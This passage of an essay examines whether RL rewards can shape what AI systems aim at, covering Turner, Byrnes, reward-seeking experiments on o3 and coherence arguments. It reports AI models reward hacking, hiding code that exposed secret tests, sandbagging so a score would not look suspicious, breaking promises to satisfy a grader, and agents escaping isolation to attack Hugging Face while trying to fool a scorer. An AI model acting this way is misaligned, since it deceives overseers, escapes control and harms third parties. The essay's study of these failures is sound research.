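An agent's observations also give it information that the reward leaves out. Suppose a coding agent runs a program and gets back a 200-token error message. At 1 or 2 bits a token, the message contains 200 to 400 bits, while the reward at the end of the task contains at most 1. The agent can use the message immediately to find the fault, but whether it retains anything for later depends on how its developers train it. A policy-gradient algorithm makes a successful attempt more likely, including the agent's response to the message, but doesn't train the agent to predict such messages.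 An algorithm that did could store much more from each episode. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that its limit of about 1 bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2023), Lu et al. treat this as a design problem, asking what information an agent should seek, how it should seek it and what it should retain.

So step 3 of the argument is right about systems that start with no knowledge of the world, can't practise under known rules and learn only from rare successes. Such systems will make little progress, but hardly anyone now tries to build them.

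### From LeCun's cake to 2025

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made the best-known version of the comparison in a conference talk in December 2016. He argued that if intelligence is a cake, learning to predict the world without labels is the cake itself, supervised learning (learning from examples with the right answers attached) is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. By his rough estimate, reward supplies a few bits for some samples, labels supply 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting missing parts of videos supplies millions.

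A year later DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned almost entirely by reinforcement learning (RL). AlphaZero could practise under the exact rules of its games, but language models couldn't learn about the world that way. Their developers ended up with something close to LeCun's recipe. They pretrain a model on text, usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply RL.

Several people returned to the comparison in 2025, when RL had become a much larger part of training. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, called RL terrible in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, though he thought everything else was much worse. He compared it to sucking supervision through a straw. A model may work on a problem for a long time, and the algorithm then applies a single final reward to every step, including wrong turns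 that happened to precede a right answer.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL cuts the information a model learns from an hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The factor grows with the time a model works before it gets a score. To check how much information pretraining supplies, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters (weights), which occupy about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That leaves about 3 bits of storage per token. But raw storage overstates what a network can hold. Thinking Machines Lab cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate GPT-4 could keep only 0.2 bits per token. The two figures for pretraining differ by a factor of 15, which is much smaller than the factor of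 at least 1,000 that Ord estimates for RL.

### How little room RL needs

*LoRA Without Regret* also reports experiments that bear on the argument. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on. It replaces each grid of weights W with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant and B and A are much smaller grids. A setting called the rank controls how small they are. If reward really carries few bits, a tiny add-on should have room for everything that RL teaches.

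Thinking Machines Lab tried this with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems. The smallest possible add-on, with a rank of 1, did as well as retraining every weight. It had 3 million parameters, or about 0.04% of the model. One of the runs used roughly 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at 1 bit per attempt the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. But in supervised learning on a large set of worked examples, small add-ons ran short of capacity and learned more slowly than the full model.

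The bits argument predicts this result, but the experiment doesn't confirm the figure of 1 bit. At 2 bits a parameter, the add-on could have held about 6 million bits, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned 320,000 bits or several times that many.

The company applies the same count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by applying RL to a pretrained model. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million episodes and at most about 5.3 million bits. If a large model pretrains on 10 trillion tokens at 1 bit each, it receives about 2 million times that much information from text.

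Although reward carries little information by these numbers, it can still change how a model works. The company ran further RL experiments on harder maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model began to check its own answers, go back when an approach failed and try alternatives, and its written reasoning grew longer. This happened both when RL trained the full model and when it trained only the small add-ons. So an update that would fit in a tiny fraction of the weights changed the model's approach to a whole class of problems, which counts directly against step 5.

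#### Why a few bits go so far

The pretrained model could already do most of what the reward encouraged, at least occasionally. In many RL algorithms, it is easy to see that learning depends on these occasional successes. Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times and succeeds 4 times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Its average score is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts this average from each score to get the attempt's advantage, which is 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. If all 16 attempts fail, the average and every advantage are 0, so the model learns nothing from the question.

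With a success rate of 0.1, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds about 81% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a success rate of 0.001. Reward can therefore strengthen an ability that sometimes appears, but when the ability is almost absent, there are very few successes to reward.

Pretraining a model on more text can make each reward more informative. Imagine a task with ten steps, all of which have to go right. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task once in 1,024 attempts, and the reward for each attempt carries about 0.011 bits on average. If more pretraining raises its success at each step to 90%, it completes the task 35% of the time, and each reward carries an average of 0.93 bits, more than 80 times as much.

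In practice, the more a model learns from text, the more developers can do with reward. The argument instead treats reward and teaching as rival ways to supply the same information.

### How much RL developers now use

RL can use a large share of the computing even if it supplies a small share of the information. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that RL added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. When the AI company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run RL at the scale of pretraining. Developers were by then spending a great deal to obtain very few bits, presumably because those bits were about doing tasks well, unlike most of the information from pretraining.

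Ord doubts that AI developers can keep increasing RL at this rate. Using OpenAI's published benchmark results for its reasoning models, he finds that 10,000 times more computing for RL improves performance about as much as 100 times more computing when the model answers. The early increases were affordable because RL started from so little. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, multiplying it by 100 only doubles the total bill. Multiplying it by 100 again makes the new bill about 50 times larger.

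He also compares RL with the jumps between generations of GPT models, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining. Earlier research suggests that matching one such jump takes about 1,000 times more computing while the model is answering. RL needs twice as many powers of ten as that, so matching the jump would take about 1,000,000 times more RL. Much of the benefit he finds is indirect, because RL teaches models to make good use of longer reasoning, which then takes more computing every time somebody asks a question.

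*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls his framing useful but the data on RL scaling thin. It adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Both points seem fair. Ord's ratio comes from a few models from one company, and a better algorithm or choice of tasks could change it. His figures give a reason to expect slower progress from RL alone, but are a poor basis for predicting that developers will stop using it.

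#### Who writes the rest

The argument also depends on the assumption that people supply any knowledge a system doesn't get from reward. This was largely true of Deep Blue, whose team set most of its thousands of feature values by hand. A programmer who writes an 800,000-bit program can at least consider every line.

Pretraining has replaced most hand programming of this kind. Developers still write the software around a language model and give the model instructions in words. But most of what the model knows comes from text that other people wrote for other purposes, and nobody has read more than a small fraction of it. Step 4 is therefore correct in that developers mostly teach capable systems rather than build them from reward. It offers less reassurance than it used to, because engineers no longer design the teaching piece by piece.

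Written instructions also show why counting bits can mislead. "Ask before deleting any backup" contains fewer than 20 bits at 2 bits a token, but it can change what an agent does in thousands of situations that its writer never considered. The instruction can be this short because the model has already learned what backups are, what counts as deleting one and how to ask.

### Whether a few bits can fix a goal

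Jacob Steinhardt made a similar point about goals in the 2013 conversation, whose transcript the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2014) also published. He thought that an AI would need many concepts to predict what people do, and that one of them would correspond to what he actually wanted, though it might not stand out to the AI among perhaps a thousand others.

Picking one item from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each episode divided the remaining candidates evenly into those that predict success and those that predict failure, ten episodes would be enough. If success is rare and an episode gives only 0.081 bits, the minimum is about 124 episodes, still far fewer than R1-Zero's 5.3 million.

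This is a lower limit on the number of episodes, and real training may need many more. Training might also change the model's habits without making it pursue any of the concepts on the list. But the calculation does show that the small amount of information in a reward signal doesn't by itself rule out reward determining what the system aims at, because if a model already has the concepts, selecting one of them takes little information.

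#### When no number of rewards is enough

The maze network that searched for green squares had a different problem. Choosing between "exit" and "green" as the goal takes only 1 bit of information. But both goals earned the same reward in every training maze, so a million more mazes like these would have supplied none of that information, while a single maze with a grey exit could have supplied some.

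A reward can carry many bits of information but few or none about a particular distinction. If the marking key contains no mistakes, a developer could train a model on 5 million maths problems and learn nothing about whether its goal is to give true answers or to match the key. A more detailed score wouldn't help unless the two goals led to different answers on some of the problems.

#### Conveying what people want

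The small amount of information in a reward is also a problem for people who hope to use reward to make AI safe. In 2013, Steinhardt described a research problem in which one agent has to learn another's utility function by interacting with it. He supposed the function might take only about a billion bits. Conveying that many bits through pass-or-fail rewards would take at least a billion episodes, nearly 190 times as many as R1-Zero had. If human wishes are anywhere near that complicated and the AI starts with no idea of them, reward won't convey them.

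Amodei suggested that an AI could explain its plans and get feedback from people, continually drawing "bits" from human values. If people answer only yes or no, their feedback has the same limit. They can convey far more by explaining what is wrong with a plan or showing the AI what they would do.

Steinhardt gave the example of a learning system that observes an expert driver and tries to infer which goals would make a person drive like that. The programmers supply a family of possible utility functions that attach different values to smooth, bumpy and slippery roads. If each type of road can take ten values, there are 1,000 possible functions, and a short drive might narrow them down to a few. Every turn of the wheel is evidence, so the system gets much more information than it would from a single rating of each journey.

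Yudkowsky noticed that the programmers had already sorted the roads into types, and said he would be very impressed if the system had formed the concept of slipperiness on its own. Language models now learn concepts like that from text without anyone labelling them. This makes Steinhardt's list of a thousand concepts more realistic than it was in 2013, and makes it less likely that developers will have to convey human wishes one bit at a time.

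Yudkowsky's main objection was that the right concept might not be on the list. He argued that an AI needs a category for the things that make people agree in order to predict them, and that this category includes all the ways of fooling them. The AI does not, on his view, need a separate category for what people would want if nobody had fooled them. Steinhardt replied that an AI would predict people better if it distinguished between their reasons for agreeing, such as careful thought and an emotional appeal.

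Steinhardt's side now looks stronger on the narrow question of whether the concept exists. People write constantly about the difference between persuading someone and tricking them, and a model that predicts this writing well probably represents the difference. Yudkowsky's worry about selection remains. If human approval is the reward, an honest answer and a successful deception can earn the same score, so the reward may carry no information in favour of honesty even when the model represents honesty accurately.

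The rewards alone in a run like R1-Zero's carry too little information to specify a goal that takes a billion bits to describe, whether it is a complete set of human values or something equally intricate that nobody wanted. Most of the detail in any such goal would have to come from pretraining. But a few dozen informative episodes could in principle be enough to select a simple goal, such as finishing the task, pleasing the marker or getting a high score, because these are easy to describe in terms that a language model already has.

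## Whether training by reward produces a system that pursues reward

A few dozen informative rewards might be enough to select a simple goal for a language model, and getting a high score is about as simple as a goal can be. That doesn't show that training does select this goal, because reward can shape a system's habits without making the system want reward. For example, a dog that learned to sit for biscuits may still sit, years later, for people who have none.

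### What a reward does to a policy

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write the policy-gradient update for a language model as

θ ← θ + (η/M) × Σ Zᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ is the model's weights and η is a small step size. The model gives M answers to a question x, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability it assigned to answer yᵢ. The term ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. Zᵢ is the advantage, which depends on the reward. If the advantage is positive, the weights move in that direction, and if it is negative, they move the opposite way. The sum includes only answers the model gave, so a better answer it never gave has no effect.

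Imagine a cleaning robot with two possible actions. It can put rubbish in the bin, which earns a reward of 1, or press the button that delivers its reward, which would earn 10. It currently chooses the bin 90% of the time and the button 10% of the time. Let each action have a strength s, and let the chance of choosing it be proportional to e^s. With a step size of 0.1 and the reward itself as Z, the update adds

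0.1 × reward × (1 − chance of the action tried)

to the strength of the action the robot tried, and subtracts the same amount from the other.

| Action tried | Reward | Change in its strength | Chance of bin afterwards | Chance of button afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin | 1 | +0.01 | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Button | 10 | +0.9 | 59.8% | 40.2% |

Each time the robot uses the bin, it becomes slightly less likely to press the button, even though pressing it would have earned ten times as many points. The 10 points affect the robot's behaviour only if it presses the button, and a single press then quadruples the chance that it will do so again. If that chance started at one in a million, the robot would have only about a 1% chance of pressing the button even once in 10,000 attempts.

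An action the robot never tries can still become more likely. If the algorithm subtracts the average score from each attempt's score and the robot sometimes drops the rubbish, a below-average attempt makes the robot less likely to try the bin and therefore more likely to press the button. But this increase would be the same if pressing the button gave no reward.

The training algorithm has an objective. Davis and Recht show that, with pass-or-fail rewards, several popular algorithms raise the probability of a correct answer, or some quantity that increases with it. But this objective doesn't specify why the model gives correct answers. Two models that give the same answers with the same probabilities score equally well on it, whatever their aims.

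### Turner's argument

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, built a general argument on this mechanism. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He doesn't expect deep RL to produce such systems by default. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.
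2. Early in training, the thoughts that lead to rewarded actions are mostly about the task.
3. Training therefore builds up habits and aims that concern the task.
4. When the system later comes to understand reward, it judges the idea of seeking it by the aims it already has.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The AI learns to notice rubbish, pick it up and put it away. Eventually it works out that the button changes how it will behave in future. If it pressed the button itself, it would become a system that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor, so an AI that cares about tidying has a reason not to. Turner thinks people mostly avoid wireheading, which means stimulating one's own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage, for a similar reason.

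Some theorems guarantee that an RL algorithm will eventually find the policy with the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner. He replies that their conditions don't hold in the real world. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so no sensible AI explores that thoroughly. If such a guarantee applied to people, he says, their own learning could force them to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

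Turner also considers the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. It does, but it selects just as strongly for systems that get anything that always accompanies reward, as the green squares did for the maze network. Turner accepts that some people value pleasure for its own sake, and he expects capable agents to care about reward somewhat, but only as a secondary aim.

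In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner uses this argument against Bostrom. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that RL methods typically involve "creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He infers that such a system will tend to wirehead as it becomes more intelligent, and that RL therefore looks unpromising. Turner calls this nonsense. He says that in modern methods, reward roughly controls how strongly each attempt changes the network (strictly, the advantage does this). He guesses that RL papers describe the purpose of RL as maximising reward because researchers adopted the phrase from engineers who talked about minimising cost, long before anyone had studied what large networks learn. He adds that Bostrom dismissed what became one of the best available tools for making AI systems behave well, since developers use RL from human feedback to train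 models such as GPT-4.

Turner is right that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow from the definition of RL. He also says there is no case in which RL has produced an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. That claim is about the evidence available in 2024, and most systems researchers had trained by RL up to then had no concept of reward.

### When the system understands its training

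Turner's argument is weakest for a system that already thinks about reward when RL begins. He says that the most direct way to become a reward optimiser is to start by making some decisions for the sake of reward. If someone eats a pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others. A robot that learns from scratch has no such thoughts, but a language model has been trained on text about examiners, exam technique and reinforcement learning. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. If the cleaning robot were built on one, the thought "what will they check?" might start with a 10% chance of occurring rather than one in a million.

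Training on varied tasks could also favour thinking about reward. Knowing about rubbish helps only with tasks that involve it, but working out what the grader (the process that scores the model's output) will reward can help with mazes, sonnets and computer programs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that this strategy works under almost any reward function, so more RL should make models more likely to discover it. Turner had considered this possibility and replied that broad training selects equally hard for simply doing the rewarded activities. That is true as long as the grader makes no mistakes. When it does, a model that predicts the grader's judgements scores higher than one that does what the developers wanted, so the update favours predicting the grader.

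The lesson of the two-action example doesn't apply to a system that plans. If a system can predict the results of an action, it can choose that action without having tried it. A planner that scored its options by predicted reward could therefore press the button as soon as it understood what the button did. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay addresses policy-gradient methods without a learned model of the world, though he suggests in the essay that its main lessons apply more widely. Reasoning models are hard to classify on this basis, because they are trained with policy gradients but can plan in words before they act.

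A reader of the 2024 essay asked about AIs that reason at length and are trained for an extremely long time with rewards for task outcomes. Turner agreed that such training could be a very bad idea, because a developer who trains for agency may well get it, but he didn't think it would lead to disaster by default. Developers have since put far more computing power into this kind of training, so his reassurance about pretraining with a little RL applies to less of current practice than it did.

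### Byrnes on the "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, expect powerful AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human text. In a 2025 book chapter, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they suggest basing rewards on measurements such as heart rate, exam results, profit and energy use. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit a user's request, and the user's satisfaction would help adjust the mix. For someone who asked for help with Spanish, the reward could be their exam results. Silver said in a podcast that a system like this would notice if making paperclips was distressing people, and would change what it was optimising for.

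Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from RL, but he expects this plan to produce an AI that doesn't care whether people live or die. He describes two ways the plan could fail.

The first problem is specification gaming, where the reward function rewards behaviour that its designers didn't want. An AI that earns reward for a user's recorded steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. An AI that earns reward for exam results in five years' time could bribe the examiner, or start by acquiring a lot of money in case it proves useful. If human feedback is part of the reward, the AI has a reason to force people to give positive feedback. Byrnes calls the options for combining 100 signals a "100-dimensional snake pit", and he thinks that the flexibility to choose among them doesn't help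 if every combination has faults like these.

The second is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns to value something other than what the reward function rewards. In the designs Byrnes has in mind, a planner judges its plans with a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. The estimate may be accurate in familiar situations but wrong in new ones, and an inventive plan is likely to lead to a new situation. Reward can correct the estimate only after the system has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was for the system to copy itself to another computer.

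Byrnes illustrates this with people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brains' reward function would rate the drug highly, but taking it conflicts with their learned values. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their own reward function to suit their values. Byrnes and Turner agree that a system need not pursue the reward that trained it. Turner uses this to dismiss one danger, but Byrnes points out that a system with other values could protect those values from its programmers.

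Engineers currently deal with both failures by training a system, watching what it does, and changing the reward or the environment if they dislike the result. Byrnes expects this to work until a system can plan well enough to foresee that someone will switch it off or edit it. He considers limiting rewards to the next hour or so but thinks this would remove the long-term planning that makes such systems attractive.

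The examples of specification gaming show which actions would earn a high reward, but not that the AI would learn to pursue them. An AI that has never bribed an examiner hasn't received any reward for doing so. Byrnes's argument therefore requires the AI to plan and its value function to rate the bribe highly. The value function might do so, or it might have come to value the user's actual ability to speak Spanish. Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect the better result, and Byrnes is right to ask them for one. But the lack of one doesn't justify his being "all-but-certain" that an AI of this kind that seemed friendly would only be pretending.

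He is much less worried about the language models of 2025, because pretraining makes a model write what people would write, so its behaviour comes largely from them. In a discussion below the essay, he called the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 a minor problem in its training that companies would probably fix very soon.

### Three possible results

Training by reward can produce a system that pursues the goal its developers intended, one that pursues something that accompanied reward in training, or one that pursues reward itself. The standard example of the second outcome, which Højmark and colleagues mention, comes from experiments published in 2022 with a video game called CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right and ignored it.

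Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model that writes code has a concept of a grader, so it could deliberately aim for a grader's approval. Suppose its developers want working programs and use a set of tests to decide the reward.

| What the model pursues | Tests are sound | Tests accept a fake answer | Model learns that the grader now ignores the tests and rewards short code |
|---|---|---|---|
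| Working code | Writes working code | Writes working code | Writes working code |
| Passing the tests | Writes working code | Fakes the answer if that is easier | Still makes the tests pass |
| The grader's approval | Writes working code | Fakes the answer if that is easier | Writes short code, whether or not it works |

When the tests are sound, nobody can tell the three models apart by their behaviour. Faulty tests expose the models that don't aim to write working code, but they don't distinguish a model that aims to pass the tests from one that aims to win approval. Telling those two apart requires changing what the model believes about the grader.

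Even this would not reveal why a model seeks approval. It may seek approval for its own sake, or to stop training from changing some other goal, as in deceptive alignment. The same model could also pursue different things in different settings. Højmark and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might follow rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary conversation but think explicitly about graders when a task resembles its training tasks.

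### Reward hacking in frontier models

Models can now often score well without doing the work, as in the table's middle column. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues describe the behaviour as common when developers use RL to teach coding. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. In its intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. Sol's cheating counts against Byrnes's expectation that companies would soon fix such behaviour.

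Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the model completes an eight-hour task by cheating, counting the attempt as a success gives a longer estimate than counting it as a failure.

Anthropic recorded that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A system that pursued only the highest score would have submitted the correct answers, unless it expected the score to be taken away. Mythos considered how someone might react to its score, which a simple habit of passing tests wouldn't lead it to do.

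In November 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what else a model learns when training rewards it for hacking. According to Højmark and colleagues, training on open reward hacking made models behave worse in situations unlike those they had trained on. Developers can partly prevent this with "inoculation prompting", in which they tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed.

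This instruction changes what a model learns, even though the model takes the same shortcut and receives the same reward with or without it. One model learns to take the shortcut with permission, and the other learns to take it against the wishes of the people it works for. This supports Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on the thinking that led to it, and not only on the rewarded action. It also means a badly designed test can teach a model more than how to pass it.

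### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, devised a way to create the situation in the table's last column. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, training manuals and transcripts of company meetings. One copy's documents might claim that graders prefer single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and the other copy's documents claim the reverse. The researchers then give both copies ordinary coding tasks and compare which quotation marks they use.

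The researchers don't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models may recognise this as a test. When they tried it, one model decided to side with the users because that was what the graders would reward. The documents also have to give the leadership or the users an opposing preference, because in earlier trials that described only one party's wishes, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

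To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, so the extra training may have been too weak to overcome it.

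They then tested four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of an RL run, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preference had more influence on the latest version than on the earliest, whether it conflicted with what the users wanted, what the leadership wanted or an invented EU law. The balance between the other parties changed much less, which makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing documents. However, the growth was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

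Choices about quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model must then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants completion | Difference |
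|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise in 91% of attempts, although this meant leaving the task unfinished and going against what it believed the leadership wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

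This is close to the choice in Turner's definition, in which a system prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. A model that cared only about finishing would have broken its promise under both sets of beliefs, and a model devoted to its developers would have done the opposite of what the late version did. Turner's claim that no such system existed is therefore hard to defend for this model on these tasks. But the model did not try to seize or alter its reward signal, so the result doesn't support Bostrom's prediction of wireheading. Training on false documents may also have had side effects the researchers didn't detect. Since these versions of o3 had received no safety training, the percentages don't describe the model the public used.

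The same method gave larger readings for models that had learned to reward hack. With gpt-oss-120b, the grader's average effect on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. With Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Reward hacking and reward-seeking seem to occur together, but a model can apparently learn a good deal of reward hacking with little reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic has found related signs inside its models. A monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

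A reward-seeking model is hard to correct by more training. If developers penalise it for lying, it may learn only that graders penalise lies in situations like that one. As long as it predicts the grader correctly, it scores as well as an honest model, so training does not correct it. Its behaviour is hard to predict when it sees no sign of a grader, because it can no longer choose actions by whether they would win approval.

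### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers found when they examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

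Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that would prove it had succeeded. Many of the agents that joined in had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had been given couldn't be used to obtain the flag. Within hours, the agents found a general method for working out the flags without using the weaknesses.

An agent that wanted only to hand in the right flag would have stopped there. These agents kept going because they believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. As far as METR understands, OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for deceptive ways to pass it. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents'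 main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Højmark and colleagues had to plant false beliefs about a grader to see whether a model would act on them. Here the agents formed a false belief on their own, and it determined what hundreds of them did. An agent that cared about the intended goal would have reported that its task was impossible. The agents' behaviour best fits the last row of the coding table, where the aim is the scorer's approval. A benchmark score doesn't normally change a model's weights, so the agents were pursuing approval even where it would bring no reward in the technical sense.

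However, the agents didn't act only to raise their own scores. Some ran experiments that would help others cheat, at the risk of failing their own tasks. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag by the wrong route and expected the scorer to disqualify them. Other agents used this argument to recruit them. But an agent that valued only its own score would still have had no reason to help. METR attributes the agents' willingness to join the attack partly to a general tendency to help their peers and partly to a belief that research into cheating would be broadly useful.

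The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and went ahead anyway. In every case METR saw where they discussed tampering with the records of their actions, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, never people. This makes a hidden long-term plan against humans a less likely explanation. They attacked another company's computers to get a passing score, which they could do without wanting anything that lasted beyond the benchmark.

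These agents were an unusual group, drawn from tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. The record was so large that METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it, and those agents were often unreliable. METR also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The tests on o3 are better evidence about the effect of training, because they compare versions of one model from different stages of the same RL run, and the later versions followed the grader more.

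## Whether consistent choice makes a system a maximiser

A model can care what its grader thinks without being a maximiser. Omohundro expected a sufficiently capable system to become one anyway, whatever its training had given it, because inconsistent choices are costly. Yudkowsky has defended a similar idea for years. People usually call it the coherence argument, and it runs as follows:

1. If no utility function fits a system's choices, someone can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.
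2. A very capable system won't let this happen.
3. Some utility function will therefore fit its choices, and it will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

If the argument works, it applies to every architecture. It would explain why Yudkowsky's "soup of heuristics" should turn into something with a utility function, which nobody explained in the 2013 conversation.

### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $10, and a trader offers it three swaps.

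| Trade | Agent now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $10 |
| Pays $1 to swap A for C | C | $9 |
| Pays $1 to swap C for B | B | $8 |
| Pays $1 to swap B for A | A | $7 |

The agent is back where it started and $3 poorer, and the trader can begin again.

Such preferences needn't be silly. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example set in 1955. An academic has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 but would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, so he slips the dean $20 to change the contract. Suppose the dean can also offer an associate professorship at $5,500. If the academic cares more about rank when the salaries differ by $500, and more about money when they differ by $1,000, his preferences form a circle. He would then pay $20 to become an associate professor and another $20 to become a full professor, which returns him to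 his first contract $60 poorer.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes the same point with pizza toppings. He says a customer who pays for a series of trades and ends up with the original topping has followed a dominated strategy, because refusing every trade does strictly better.

He then extends the idea from circles to prices. Robert runs a hospital and wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. A $1,000,000 liver transplant would save one child, and a $100,000 dialysis machine would save three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more lives for less money. Once no other way of spending the budget would save more lives, his choices are consistent with some price for a life. For example, he might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option that costs more than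 $600,000.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that this proves little. Robert may never have thought of a price, and if no option costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, a price of $510,000 fits his choices as well as $590,000. The argument also assumes that Robert wants to save lives.

Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he suggests that people couldn't spot the inconsistencies left in a machine much more intelligent than they are, so it would still look consistent to them.

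### The expected-utility theorem

The best-known mathematical result behind the argument is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944. It concerns preferences among gambles, where a certain outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. The theorem has four conditions, called axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
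- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% would bring the same result either way. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

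An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

We can work out an agent's utilities from its choices between gambles. Suppose an agent would most like a month in Rome and least like to stay at home. We assign the month a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. The agent then chooses between a week in Rome for certain and a gamble that gives it the month with probability p and home otherwise. If it is indifferent when p is 0.7, the week has a utility of 0.7. We can now predict that the agent will prefer a 40% chance of the month to a 50% chance of the week, with home otherwise in both cases, because the first has an expected utility of 0.4 and the second 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. These three utilities summarise its choices among infinitely many gambles. Doubling all three would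 leave the predictions unchanged, because only their relative sizes matter.

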